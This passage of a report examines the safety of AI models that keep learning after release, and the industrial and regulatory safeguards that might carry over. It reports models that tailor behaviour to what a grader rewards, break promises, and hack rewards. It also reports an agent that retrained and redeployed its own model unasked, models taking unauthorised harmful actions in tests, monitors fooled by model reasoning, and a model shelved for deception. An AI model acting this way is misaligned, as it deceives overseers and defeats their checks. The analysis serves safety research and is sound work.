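where $G_f$ means that the grader prefers $f$, and $D_{\neg f}$ that the other party prefers the alternative. Suppose the first copy uses the style in 70 percent of its programs and the second in 30 percent. The gap is then 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that sided with users would have a negative gap, and a model that ignored both would have a gap near zero. For most of their analysis, Højmark and colleagues convert the rates to log-odds, so that styles the model already uses nearly always or almost never can still register a shift.

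The documents reverse both preferences because, if they changed only the grader's, a model that adopted the grader's preferred style might simply be assuming that users like it too. The researchers also couldn't just state the conflict in the prompt, since a capable model may recognise a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and wrote its code the way users preferred. To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please.

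They then tested checkpoints from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capability, without safety training. The tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew during training. The checkpoints' behavior changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so later checkpoints weren't simply better at absorbing the documents.

In another test, the model had explicitly promised to be honest and could finish its task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise in about 300 runs per condition.

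| | Documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents in which the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the 87 percent doesn't mean that those documents made it less honest. The large change came from the documents in which the grader rewards honesty. This checkpoint could keep a promise, but whether it did depended heavily on what it expected the grader to reward.

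Training on reward hacking had a similar effect. A version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests had an average gap of 86 points in favour of the grader, up from 33 in the original. Hacks like those Composer found might therefore change a model's behaviour beyond the tasks where it learned them, although Composer's were much milder.

These results are limited because they come from o3 checkpoints that had no safety training and were not the model OpenAI released. Most of the evidence comes from coding, the trend varied from test to test, and the promise test compares only two checkpoints. Højmark and colleagues also can't rule out that some unnoticed feature of the documents favoured one side. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), a course project by vigji, looked for the same effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of reinforcement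 learning, and found none. One course project on a different model can't overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning won't always make a model reward-seeking.

### Why varied training might encourage it

If reward-seeking does emerge, more varied training may favour it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as trying to please the grader.

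A simplified calculation shows the idea. Suppose that training consists of 1,000 updates and that each multiplies the odds of the strategies it reinforces by 1.01. In a single environment, a trick that works only there and the general habit of asking what the grader wants both grow by the same factor:

$$1.01^{1000} \approx 21{,}000$$

If the general habit starts out a thousand times rarer than the trick, it stays a thousand times rarer. If the updates are instead spread over ten environments, each with its own trick, then each trick gets 100 updates and grows by a factor of only $1.01^{100} \approx 2.7$. The general habit grows with all 1,000 updates and ends up nearly eight times as common as any of the tricks.

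This calculation overstates the general habit's advantage, because it assumes that an update strengthens a strategy equally however rarely the model uses it. It would also favour harmless general skills, such as reading instructions carefully. *Physics of RL*, a post that develops a fuller toy model, finds that even a very rare tendency towards reward-seeking can come to dominate if the training is varied enough. But a developer can't use a toy model to work out how rare the tendency is in a real system, or how much variety would let it dominate.

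Real use is about as varied as training can get, so on this argument it would favour reward-seeking. But the main grader in live training is often the user. Working out what each user will approve of is close to ordinary helpfulness when the user can judge the work, but otherwise it is closer to what Williams and colleagues saw in their simulated therapy and booking chatbots. A live model might also learn how its developer turns users' reactions into rewards. Højmark and colleagues had to invent documents about the grader, but Cursor has published real ones, including an example of its reward values. A later training run could include these documents.

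Reward-seeking would weaken the tests developers rely on before each update. A model that correctly predicts what a test rewards can pass it without sharing the developer's aims, and further training on the same scores would not penalize the difference. Reading the model's reasoning can help detect this, but the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

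### The same mistake in every copy

If 10,000 employees each have a 1 percent chance of misjudging a certain kind of request, about 100 of them will get it wrong. Copies of a model are far more likely to fail together because they share the same weights. If 10,000 copies see similar requests, nearly all of them may get it wrong, or nearly none, even if their average performance is the same as the employees'.

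Shared errors also make it less useful to have one copy check another. Suppose that each makes a mistake on a fraction $p$ of tasks and that the correlation between their mistakes is $\rho$. The chance that both are wrong is

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

If $p$ is 1 percent and the mistakes are independent, both are wrong once in 10,000 tasks. If the correlation is 0.5, both are wrong about once in 200 tasks, 50 times as often.

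Copies of a frozen model already share the same flaws, as did copies of Google's ad-click model, which ran in many data centres at once. Continual learning mainly shortens the time between acquiring a flaw and spreading it. Developers test a frozen model for weeks before it reaches users, but with a five-hour cycle, a flaw learned in the morning could be in every copy by the evening.

A change could also spread outside the training pipeline, through an agent's own actions. In *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (2026), the security research company Irregular used one open model to power both a coding agent and an application the agent had to maintain. The application translated plain-language requests into an invented query language and initially got every test query wrong. Irregular told the agent only that users were getting incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system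 work. The agent identified the model as the cause, trained it on new examples, and replaced the shared copy, although nobody had told it to train or deploy anything.

The application and all future instances of the agent then ran on the new weights. Irregular also showed that such an update could remove a learned refusal, and could make the model memorise sensitive information and reproduce it later. The researchers had given the agent the weights, training tools and permission to deploy, a combination few companies would give a coding agent. Agents were less likely to propose training when there was an obvious fix in the application's own code. Even capable agents often failed to complete the whole update. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about the effects of access than about a general tendency to self-modify.

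Recommenders and ad systems have also caused harm on a huge scale, and companies often recognised it late. Facebook's 2018 ranking change affected a service with more than two billion users. In November 2018, more than a year after Myanmar's army began its mass killings of Rohingya people, the company accepted an outside report's conclusion that it hadn't done enough to stop people using the platform to incite violence there. It is hard to establish how much of the incitement spread because of Facebook's ranking rather than because people posted it there.

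Facebook's ad system is a clearer example of a harm visible only in aggregate. In 2019 Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues bought job ads and aimed them at the same broad audiences. In the most extreme cases, the system showed ads for lumber jobs to an audience that was 90 percent male and ads for supermarket cashiers to one that was 85 percent female. No user could have noticed this from their own ads. In 2022 Facebook's parent company, Meta, settled a US government lawsuit about housing ads and agreed to change how it delivered them.

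Industrial systems also operate at large scale, and even a system that only ranks things can contribute to irreversible harm. Agents differ because they can cause harm without a person deciding to act on their output. A Facebook user still had to read a post and act on it, and most didn't. If many copies of an agent learn the same bad shortcut, they can all act on it the same day.

### Skills that arrive after release

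An ad-click model that learns for ten years gets better at predicting clicks, but a general model could gain abilities that its developer never tested for, and some would be dangerous. For example, thousands of security engineers might use a model to look for flaws in their own systems. Each session is legitimate, but if updates combine the lessons from all of them, anyone with an account can use the same skill in the next checkpoint, including people who want to attack those systems.

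Small improvements could have a large effect on long tasks. If a task has $n$ steps and the agent gets each one right with probability $s$, its chance of finishing without a mistake is $s^n$. For 100 steps,

$$0.98^{100} \approx 0.13 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.995^{100} \approx 0.61$$

Raising per-step reliability by 1.5 percentage points therefore makes success more than four times as likely. The effect may be weaker for real agents, which can recover from mistakes. Still, the formula applies to break-ins as well as software projects, and a developer who saw routine coding become slightly more reliable would have little reason to suspect a jump in attacks.

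Refusal tests could miss such a change, and capability tests from before the update would be out of date. In one small example, saved lessons corrected formatting errors made by some of Zhao and colleagues' agents, which let those agents finish harmful tasks.

No published case shows a model acquiring a seriously dangerous ability through live training. Composer's measured gains from live updates were modest. If live learning stays that slow, most new abilities will keep appearing in large releases, where developers already look for them. The concern would be more pressing if developers solved the problem Patel describes and models learned efficiently from single experiences, because one skilled user could then teach the model something new.

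### How much can ordinary engineering handle?

Running many copies of a model also helps to uncover problems. A flaw that occurs once in a million tasks will appear about every 100 days at a firm whose staff complete 10,000 tasks a day, and about once a day in a model that does a million. One correction can then reach every copy, whereas a firm would have to retrain its staff one by one. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for incidents like the four it had found, and it found no others as severe. An employer could never examine human work so thoroughly. But somebody has to know what to look for, and the January incident was in Anthropic's records for seven months before anyone noticed it.

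Developers can also limit what an agent can do. Qi and colleagues list the usual controls, including sandboxes, minimal permissions, spending limits and human approval for certain actions. These controls are especially useful for a model that keeps learning because they don't depend on its weights, so they still work when an update makes the model less cautious.

The September assessment supports this view. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour in the company's tests. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. Ordinary new releases had therefore reduced the problem, but the newer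 models took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the test may not predict their behaviour on the real internet.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, leaned even further towards an engineering explanation, treating the cases as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. By September the company had concluded that the models had also reasoned badly. When it showed Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident one at a time, the model classified 79 percent of them as signs of a real system. During the incident, it had clearly done so for only about 1 percent of its actions. When the model was about to commit to the malicious package, stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of replies acknowledging this possibility from about 11 to 88 percent, but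 the model went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was live stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

Isolation is also of limited use when the agent's job requires the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model also took unauthorised actions.

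Human permission is more flexible than isolation, but a person can review only so much. The Mythos 5 run contained 1,881 actions, and approving them all at 30 seconds each would have taken almost 16 hours. It is more practical to require approval for only a few kinds of action, such as paying, publishing, deleting and contacting outsiders. Several of the worst steps in the four incidents were of these kinds.

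A written instruction is a poor substitute for a control that the software enforces. Mythos 5 stopped 90 percent of the time when Anthropic inserted a reminder to stay within the task's scope immediately before the next action, but only 40 percent of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. The model's own recent activity had largely outweighed the instruction.

The choice of monitor matters for a similar reason. The classifiers that ship with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. But a monitor that read the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, because it judged from that reasoning that the environment was simulated and no one was being harmed. If a developer used such a monitor's verdicts, or users' approvals, as a reward in live training, it would reward the model for whatever explanations got its actions approved.

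## Which industrial safeguards would carry over?

Industrial teams use safeguards at several points in a model update, from checking new data to restoring an old version. Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* describes a fairly complete set of them. Uber runs more than 400 machine learning applications on one platform, with over 20,000 training jobs a month, and retrains many models daily or weekly. Nobody could inspect that many updates by hand, so software does most of the checking. This works well for faults that are easy to detect automatically, such as a missing column or a jump in prediction error. Language models have faults like these too, but their worst faults are often harder for software to detect because they look like ordinary text.

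### Checks on the data and the people who supply it

Before training, Uber's software checks the data for values of the wrong type, missing values and shifts in distribution. Underwood lists similar alarm conditions for Google's models, including a batch that is incomplete, too big, too small or unusual in one slice of the data.

Data checks carry over fully for faults in the pipeline. They require the developer to know what normal data looks like, and records of chats and agent sessions have many properties to measure, such as the share of examples that the pipeline discards. Tracking that share might have exposed Composer's broken tool calls early, because Cursor was discarding those examples and the share would have risen as the model learned to produce them. A developer could also exclude conversations from a period when servers were garbling answers.

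These checks do little about well-formed text from which a model would learn the wrong lesson. Uber expects a version of this problem as it adopts models that represent meaning as vectors, because its statistical tests may miss a change in what the inputs mean. The attacks on agents' memories that use no false content would pass all of these checks.

The next safeguard limits how much any one user can teach the model. Bursztein recommends capping the number of training examples per user, or giving less weight to each further example from the same person. If a user's $n$-th rating counts for $1/n$, then 1,000 ratings count for only

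$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{1000} \approx 7.5$$

Limits on each account's influence would partly carry over. An attacker who spreads 1,000 ratings over 1,000 accounts still has all of them counted, so the limits depend on accounts being expensive or hard to create. Many users of frontier models pay, which helps somewhat. But a few large companies may supply most of the honest feedback on a specialised subject, and a strict cap would discard much of it. The cap also has to apply within each subject, or an attacker can stay under it and still dominate a topic that few people rate.

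### Release gates

A release gate is a set of tests that a checkpoint must pass before users get it. For abuse filters, Bursztein recommends a "golden dataset" of known attacks and normal content that every new version must classify correctly. McGlohon advises testing each new snapshot of a model on labelled data. In *The ML Test Score*, Breck, Cai and colleagues set out 28 tests and monitoring needs for production systems at Google. *What's your ML test score* (2017), a practitioner's summary of such tests, identifies automated quality checks as the hard part, because a recommender's output can change between versions without getting worse. Such checks are even harder for a language model, which can phrase the same good answer in many ways.

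A gate is easy to carry over, and Cursor has run one on a five-hour cycle, but confidence in its results carries over less well. Suppose that one candidate in ten is harmful and the gate catches 95 percent of those. With one candidate a month, a harmful version gets through about once in 17 years. With one every five hours, it happens about nine times a year. Small updates are probably harmful less often than large ones, but their rate of harm would have to be nearly 150 times lower to cancel the difference.

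Retries also make a bad update more likely to pass. If a bad update has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, and the pipeline submits 20 similar ones, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64 percent. A developer who counts only the successful attempt will treat the pass as stronger evidence than it is.

Kicker, the maker of the health assistant, tested a gate for changes to an agent's instructions. A new version had to remain useful, and it could score at most 0.1 for risk in its worst category of violation and no higher than the version it would replace. One confirmed leak in a test for unauthorised disclosure blocked the update, even if a later repair fixed the leak. The gate rejected 20 of 21 attempts, 12 for safety and eight for usefulness, and the assistant kept its current instructions whenever nothing passed. The researchers deliberately proposed risky changes,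 so the rejection rate is weak evidence about ordinary updates. Still, combining a fixed ceiling with a comparison to the current version is worth copying, because the comparison alone can miss a large decline.

### How 144 passes can add up to a failure

Suppose that a model correctly refuses 99 percent of dangerous requests. It updates 144 times in 30 days, and each update lowers correct refusals by 0.1 percent of their current level. The gate rejects any checkpoint that scores more than two percentage points below the previous one. No single drop exceeds a tenth of a point, so every update passes. At the end of the month the refusal rate is

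$$0.99 \times 0.999^{144} \approx 0.857$$

This is a fall of about 13 percent. The model now grants about 14 percent of dangerous requests, up from 1 percent. If the gate had compared each checkpoint with the original release, using the same two-point margin, it would have stopped the 21st update, after four and a half days.

Tightening the margin is a poor substitute, because one drop is too small to measure. To detect a fall from rate $p_1$ to $p_2$ four times out of five, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the developer needs to test each version on roughly

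$$n \approx (1.64 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

prompts. For a single update in this example, that is about 130,000. For the whole month's fall, fewer than 50 are enough.

Underwood suggested predicting a retrained model's reliability from a moving average of its recent runs, which makes sense for spotting a stalled pipeline. This would help only slightly with refusals, because the average of the last ten checkpoints would be only about half a point above the newest one, well inside the margin.

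This problem is known in medical regulation as "bio-creep". *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulated a manufacturer that kept submitting new versions of a model. Each version was acceptable compared with the one in use, but it lost a little on one measure of accuracy and gained only half that amount on the other. Quality declined consistently under a policy that compared each submission with the latest approved version, while two policies that compared it with every version approved so far kept the decline under control.

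Comparing a new version with all earlier ones also protects improvements made after the first release. The margin then has to allow for luck, because the best of 144 noisy scores will be somewhat too high.

The developer still needs to compare each checkpoint with the previous one to trace a sudden fault to one batch of data. A fixed test also becomes less useful over time, because attackers find new methods and a model tested on it 144 times a month may start to fit it. The developer therefore has to keep some test cases out of training, replace them over time, and keep the original release available to run the new test on it too.

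### Trial runs, canaries and holdback groups

After the offline tests, Uber often runs a candidate model alongside the live one on the same inputs and records the candidate's outputs without showing them to anyone. By late 2025, this "shadow testing" covered more than three quarters of the company's critical online uses. Bursztein recommends the same practice for abuse filters and calls it a "dark launch".

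It works for a model that predicts a taxi's arrival time, because the hidden prediction has no effect on the next input. A chatbot's hidden reply does matter to what follows. The user's next message answers the live model, so the developer can compare only one reply at a time. With agents the difficulty grows, because the software can't carry out the candidate's actions without affecting the world. If the candidate chooses the same action as the live model 98 percent of the time, the chance that it is still on the same path after 50 steps is

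$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

Once the paths separate, the records no longer show how a website or a tool would have responded.

Simulation can supply the missing responses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) forecasts misaligned behaviour by simulating deployment with internal traffic from the company's coding agent, Codex. OpenAI also evaluated a new monitor for long-running agents by replaying a small set of earlier internal cases. The accuracy of the forecasts depends on how closely the simulation matches real deployment and on whether the model behaves the same way when it suspects a test. Hidden trial runs therefore carry over partly to chatbots, and to agents only with a good simulator.

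A canary release gives the new version to some users. Uber starts with a small share, watches its business metrics, and raises the share in stages. Crashes, slow answers and garbled text show up within minutes, in a language model as much as in a recommender, but rare harms don't. If an agent does a million tasks a day and 1 percent of them go to the new version for an hour, that version completes about 417 tasks. If none of them causes harm, the $3/n$ rule excludes only harms more frequent than one in 140.

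Limiting a release to a small share of traffic also reduces how many people encounter a fault, but one faulty agent can still delete a company's records. The developer can give canary agents fewer permissions, but then learns less about how they behave with full permissions. It can also release to employees first. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes moving from sandboxed research to closely monitored internal use and then to public release. Employees can report odd behaviour quickly, but they are a poor sample of the people who ask a chatbot for comfort.

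Detecting slow effects requires a holdback group, whose members stay on an old version for weeks or months. *Focusing on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes a related method that Google used for search ads. Google showed two groups of users different ads for a long period and then showed both groups the same ads, so any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what users had learned. Users who saw poor ads had learned to ignore ads, which a short test would have missed. Google went on to halve the number of ads in mobile search.

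Holdback groups would carry over partly, and they are the best safeguard on the list for detecting slow harm to users. A chatbot developer could use one to look for growing dependence on the model or for the effects of mild flattery. The old model would need access to fresh search results, or the comparison would mix the effects of learned behaviour with those of stale knowledge. The method also misses harm to outsiders, such as people whose data leaks through insecure code. With a new checkpoint every five hours, a 90-day comparison spans 432 checkpoints, so it can show that the learning process is harmful but provides little evidence about the newest version.

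### Alarms, rollback and a fallback model

Once a model is live, Uber tracks its speed, its availability and statistics on its predictions, such as their distribution and how well the predicted probabilities match outcomes. Uber now detects regressions within hours, whereas they used to last for days. If errors, delays or processor use cross a threshold during a rollout, software automatically restores the last good version.

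Those triggers carry over fully, but a sycophantic model can answer just as quickly and reliably as an honest one. Telling them apart requires measuring behaviour, as Cursor did with the chart of edit rates that alerted it to Composer's needless questions. Uber plans to monitor its own agents for policy compliance and invented facts. OpenAI's monitor for long-running agents reads the whole sequence of actions, looks for signs that the model is getting around a restriction, and can pause the session. The user then decides whether to let it continue. This handles false alarms well, but it relies on users to object to a shortcut that may have saved them work. If the model keeps learning, an alarm should also pause training, because the model may otherwise train on the suspect sessions while people are still investigating them.

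Rollback carries over fully for the weights, since the developer only has to load a saved checkpoint. But in the refusal example, restoring the previous checkpoint would recover less than 0.1 of the 13 percentage points lost. The developer has to return to a version that passed a fixed test, and that version may be weeks old.

The data that caused the fault also survives a rollback. Kicker reports a similar problem with an assistant's memory. An itinerary entry was deleted and confirmed gone, but an entry reappeared after the assistant had sat idle for 11 minutes, because the conversation it came from was still stored. A restored model that resumes training on the same logs could also relearn its fault. The developer therefore needs a record of which data went into each checkpoint so that it can set the suspect data aside, although neither the rollback nor removing the data reverses what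 an agent has already done.

The last safeguard is a fallback, something simpler or older that takes over when the current model fails. Uber prepares fallback plans for its rollouts. An online shop whose recommender breaks can show its bestsellers. A chatbot company can send requests to an older frozen model if it keeps enough servers ready. An agent halfway through a long task is harder to replace, because the older model may be unable to continue the work. The best fallback may then be to stop and ask a person.

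| Safeguard | Depends on | Carries over? |
|---|---|---|
| Data checks | Knowing what normal data looks like | Fully for pipeline faults, hardly for misleading content |
| Limits on each user's influence | Accounts being costly to create | Partly |
| Release gates | A test for the right failure and a fixed reference | Partly |
| Hidden trial runs | Outputs that don't change later inputs | Partly for chatbots, hardly for agents without a simulator |
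| Canary releases | Faults that are frequent and quick to appear | Fully for obvious faults, hardly for rare harms |
| Holdback groups | Months of waiting and harm that falls on the user | Partly |
| Live alarms | A measurable sign of bad behaviour | Fully for technical faults, partly for behaviour |
| Rollback | A known good checkpoint and records of the training data | Fully for weights, hardly for actions |
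| Fallback model | Spare capacity and tasks that can change hands | Fully for chatbots, partly for agents |

### One launch that passed and one that didn't

OpenAI had many of these safeguards in April 2025, when it released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. The main failure was in the release gate. The tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, while OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. It had no test for sycophancy, and the expert testers who had doubts could not block the launch. OpenAI had also tested each change separately before combining them, and each had looked beneficial.

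The staged rollout was too short to help. It ran from Thursday, April 24, to Friday, and the problem became clear only on Sunday. OpenAI doesn't mention a long-term holdback group in its account. Such a group could hardly have stopped a two-day launch, but it might have revealed the milder flattery that users had apparently been receiving for weeks.

Rollback worked, but it took about 24 hours. OpenAI said this was to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems, but didn't break down the time. It probably took so long because a model with hundreds of millions of users runs on many servers, and engineers have to reload them a few at a time while the rest keep answering requests. Rollback is easy during a canary release because most servers still run the old version, but OpenAI had given up that advantage by Friday.

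The company can now stop its research models much faster. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a research workload stops producing output within 35 seconds of the order. But stopping a research model is easier than replacing a deployed one, because nobody depends on a research run's next answer, while ChatGPT's users need another model to take over.

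In September 2026 a gate did stop a release. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). On September 28 the company instead announced that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) cites OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, who said the model was too deceptive and went beyond what people had asked without checking back. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) adds that the model had become more persistent, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

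After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to let problems such as deception block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. Seventeen months later, it blocked a launch partly because of deception. This is good evidence that a release gate can work despite commercial pressure if it measures the right thing and can stop a release. There was a real temptation to release Astra, because the persistence that made it more useful seems to have been closely tied to its unauthorised actions. Astra would probably have passed a test of task performance alone, just as GPT-4o did well in its A/B test.

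The Astra case is weaker evidence about a model that never stops learning, because Astra was a single large release with a clear predecessor for comparison and weeks left before launch. If the same persistence had developed over 144 small updates, no single update would have called for a decision by the head of safety. An absolute bar could still have stopped the process if OpenAI had applied it to every checkpoint.

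### Why speed and testing conflict

Underwood argued in 2021 that speed depends on reliability, because a team can release models quickly only if it has good monitoring and people trained to respond. Speed and reliability go together for ad models because the important tests give results within hours. They conflict when a harm takes longer to appear than the model takes to change. GPT-4o's flattery became clear about two days after the rollout ended. With a new checkpoint every five hours, nine or ten more would have gone out by then, and about five more during the rollback.

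With on-policy training, slowing releases for testing means either fewer updates or data from an older model. If proper testing takes two weeks and developers wait until users have the tested checkpoint before collecting more data, the model gets 26 updates a year instead of 1,750. If they keep training in the meantime, the data comes from a released version about 67 checkpoints behind the one in training.

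There is a standard correction for stale data. It gives each example a weight according to how much more likely the current model, $\pi_\theta$, is to produce it than the old one:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $a_t$ is the $t$-th token and $s_t$ is the text before it. If each of 500 tokens has become 1 percent more likely, the weight is $1.01^{500}$, or about 145. A few such examples can outweigh all the others in a batch. The correction is therefore more practical for a short code completion than for a long agent session.

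Part of the conflict disappears if only a small group uses the newest checkpoint, because on-policy training needs reactions to the current model but not from every user. Volunteers could use the fast-changing version while everyone else stays on a release that has been tested for months. After GPT-4o, OpenAI planned an opt-in "alpha" phase to gather feedback before launches, and a similar group could supply training data.

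Learning from volunteers alone suits only very large products. If 1 percent of users volunteered, collecting the data that now takes five hours to gather would take three weeks, although Cursor Tab would still get four million requests a day from them. Volunteers may also want different things from other users, and an attacker has more influence in a small group.

### Fast parts, private models and batches

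Another compromise is to let some parts of the system learn quickly while the rest changes slowly. ByteDance updates the rows for users and videos within minutes and the shared network once a day. A frontier developer could keep the main weights fixed between tested releases and put new lessons into notes or a small adapter. If an adapter causes problems, the developer can switch it off without reloading the whole model.

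Baseten's *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (2026) explains why the division is hard to get right. If one part of a network learns to signal danger in a new way while another part still relies on the old signal, the two can no longer communicate. Freezing the connection prevents this only if it is done before the interference happens, and it limits everything learned later. Freezing too early also leaves the system stuck with poor representations. A small component can also do large harm, as when saved lessons made the agents carry out more harmful tasks. Fast components therefore need their own safety tests, and moving their lessons into the main weights should count as a full release.

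A developer could also train a separate version for each customer. Jackson and colleagues are exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organisations, whose coding habits differ from the average. Baseten predicts thousands of narrow models, each of which developers can update and roll back separately. It sells the infrastructure for running such models, so it has a commercial interest in the prediction, but its main argument is reasonable. A model that only handles insurance claims has less to forget and is easier to test.

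Separate versions also limit the damage from bad feedback, since a customer who supplies it mostly harms its own model. But the developer would have far more to test. A thousand customers on a five-hour cycle would produce 144,000 checkpoints a month, each with little data behind it. A customer with 1,000 tasks a day completes about 208 per cycle, enough to reveal only common faults. A customer might also be willing to train away a refusal that protects other people, so the developer would have to keep some tests and permissions out of the customer's control.

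The most cautious option is to store experience and learn from it in batches. This gives late labels time to arrive and lets engineers remove poisoned or garbled data before the model trains on it. Baseten says that, for a well-defined task, ten training runs on 100,000 examples each differ little from one run on a million. It offers no experiment to support this, and the order of training clearly mattered in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's tests on different tasks.

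A developer that trains in batches loses on-policy data from live users, but it can compensate by turning the logs into simulated tasks for the current model to practise on, as Brown suggests. It can also train on what people finally wrote, as Tencent did. The model will be slower to pick up new skills, though search can keep many of its facts current.

A monthly batch might weaken refusals as much as 144 small updates would. But the developer would see the whole 13 percent decline in a single comparison before any user received the new version, and fewer than 50 test prompts would usually be enough to detect it.

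## Can outside testing and regulation follow a model that keeps changing?

A developer can run its release gate on every checkpoint, but an outside evaluator, such as a government's AI security institute, usually receives one checkpoint, tests it for days or weeks, and writes a report. If the model has kept learning during that time, the report describes a version that is no longer in use.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative described this problem in January 2026. Users of a frozen model get the version that evaluators tested, but if the model keeps learning, they get later versions. With Cursor's five-hour update cycle, the model would be 67 checkpoints past the tested version by the end of a two-week evaluation.

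More testing could make the results less reliable. If test conversations enter the training data, the model may learn to pass evaluations rather than to be safe. It may also learn that formal, systematic questions tend to come from testers, and answer them more cautiously than other questions. After an accident, investigators would have to work out whether the cause was the original training, something the model learned in deployment, or both.

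The Initiative wants evaluators to state how long their results remain valid and what should trigger a new test. No one can yet calculate that period in advance. In the earlier example of a model that loses 0.1 percent of its refusals with each update, the measured refusal rate would be more than two percentage points too high after four and a half days, while the model's score on a Python test might stay accurate for months.

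### Four proposed remedies

The Initiative proposes four remedies and concedes that none is fully developed. Parts of each already exist.

A drift bound would require a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, and would trigger a new evaluation if it moved further. Developers can already compare each checkpoint with the original release, and Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues can prove such limits for small classifiers. But researchers have not agreed on how to measure distance for a frontier model, and a model that changes little on average can still change a lot on rare requests.

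Update logs would record what the model learned in deployment, so that investigators could trace a change in behaviour. Developers need these records to roll back updates, but sharing them with outsiders would raise privacy problems, because much of the training data would be users' conversations.

The Initiative also suggests separating the parts of a model that learn from stable parts that would hold its safety behaviour. A frozen base model with a small trainable adapter comes close to this. But safety training changes the same weights as other training, so developers can't freeze the safety behaviour on its own. A separate filter that screens requests is easier to keep unchanged.

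The most ambitious remedy is continuous certification, in which regulators would watch a model's behaviour in real time instead of approving it once. No frontier developer has publicly agreed to this. The closest precedent for approving a product that will change is in medicine.

### Approving a medical device's changes in advance

In the United States, the maker of a medical device generally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This requirement is a heavy burden for makers who want to retrain their software. In December 2022 Congress explicitly authorized the agency to approve planned changes along with the device, through a predetermined change control plan.

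The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes what an AI device's plan should contain, and the FDA issued the current version of this guidance in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change, how often it will happen, whether software will make it automatically, and whether it will reach every device or only some hospitals. The FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the maker can test.
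- The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain, test and release each new version, and what results a version has to achieve.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes.

The maker can then introduce the listed changes without applying again, as long as it follows the protocol and the device keeps its intended use. If the maker departs from the protocol, for example by judging the results against a different reference standard, it will probably need new permission even for a listed change.

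The FDA gives a hypothetical example of software that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as the software's ability to detect instability stays within a fixed margin of the original device's. One retrained version meets this condition and goes to hospitals. Another turns out to predict instability before it begins. The maker would need a new submission to market that ability, because the plan doesn't mention it and includes no method for testing it.

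Because every comparison is with the original device, small losses are less likely to build up unnoticed, as they did in the refusal example.

### How much have companies used the plans?

In two studies of AI devices authorised by the FDA, fewer than a fifth of the devices had a predetermined change control plan. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. According to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, it found plans for 43 of them (5.4 percent), and published information on 72 percent of those plans covered all four elements it looked for. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 28 plans among 168 devices from 2024 (16.7 percent). The studies probably counted differently,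 since 28 plans in 2024 would leave only 15 for 2023 and 2025 together.

There is even less evidence about devices that learn by themselves. The guidance covers automatic updates, which it also calls "continuous learning", and allows for anything from yearly to continuous changes. But in late 2024 the FDA's Jessica Paulsen said the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI device, Healthcare Dive reported. According to *AEGIS*, a paper from October 2026, AI devices on the market are still generally locked after authorisation. The precedent therefore shows how a regulator can approve planned retraining, but it provides almost no experience with products that change continuously.

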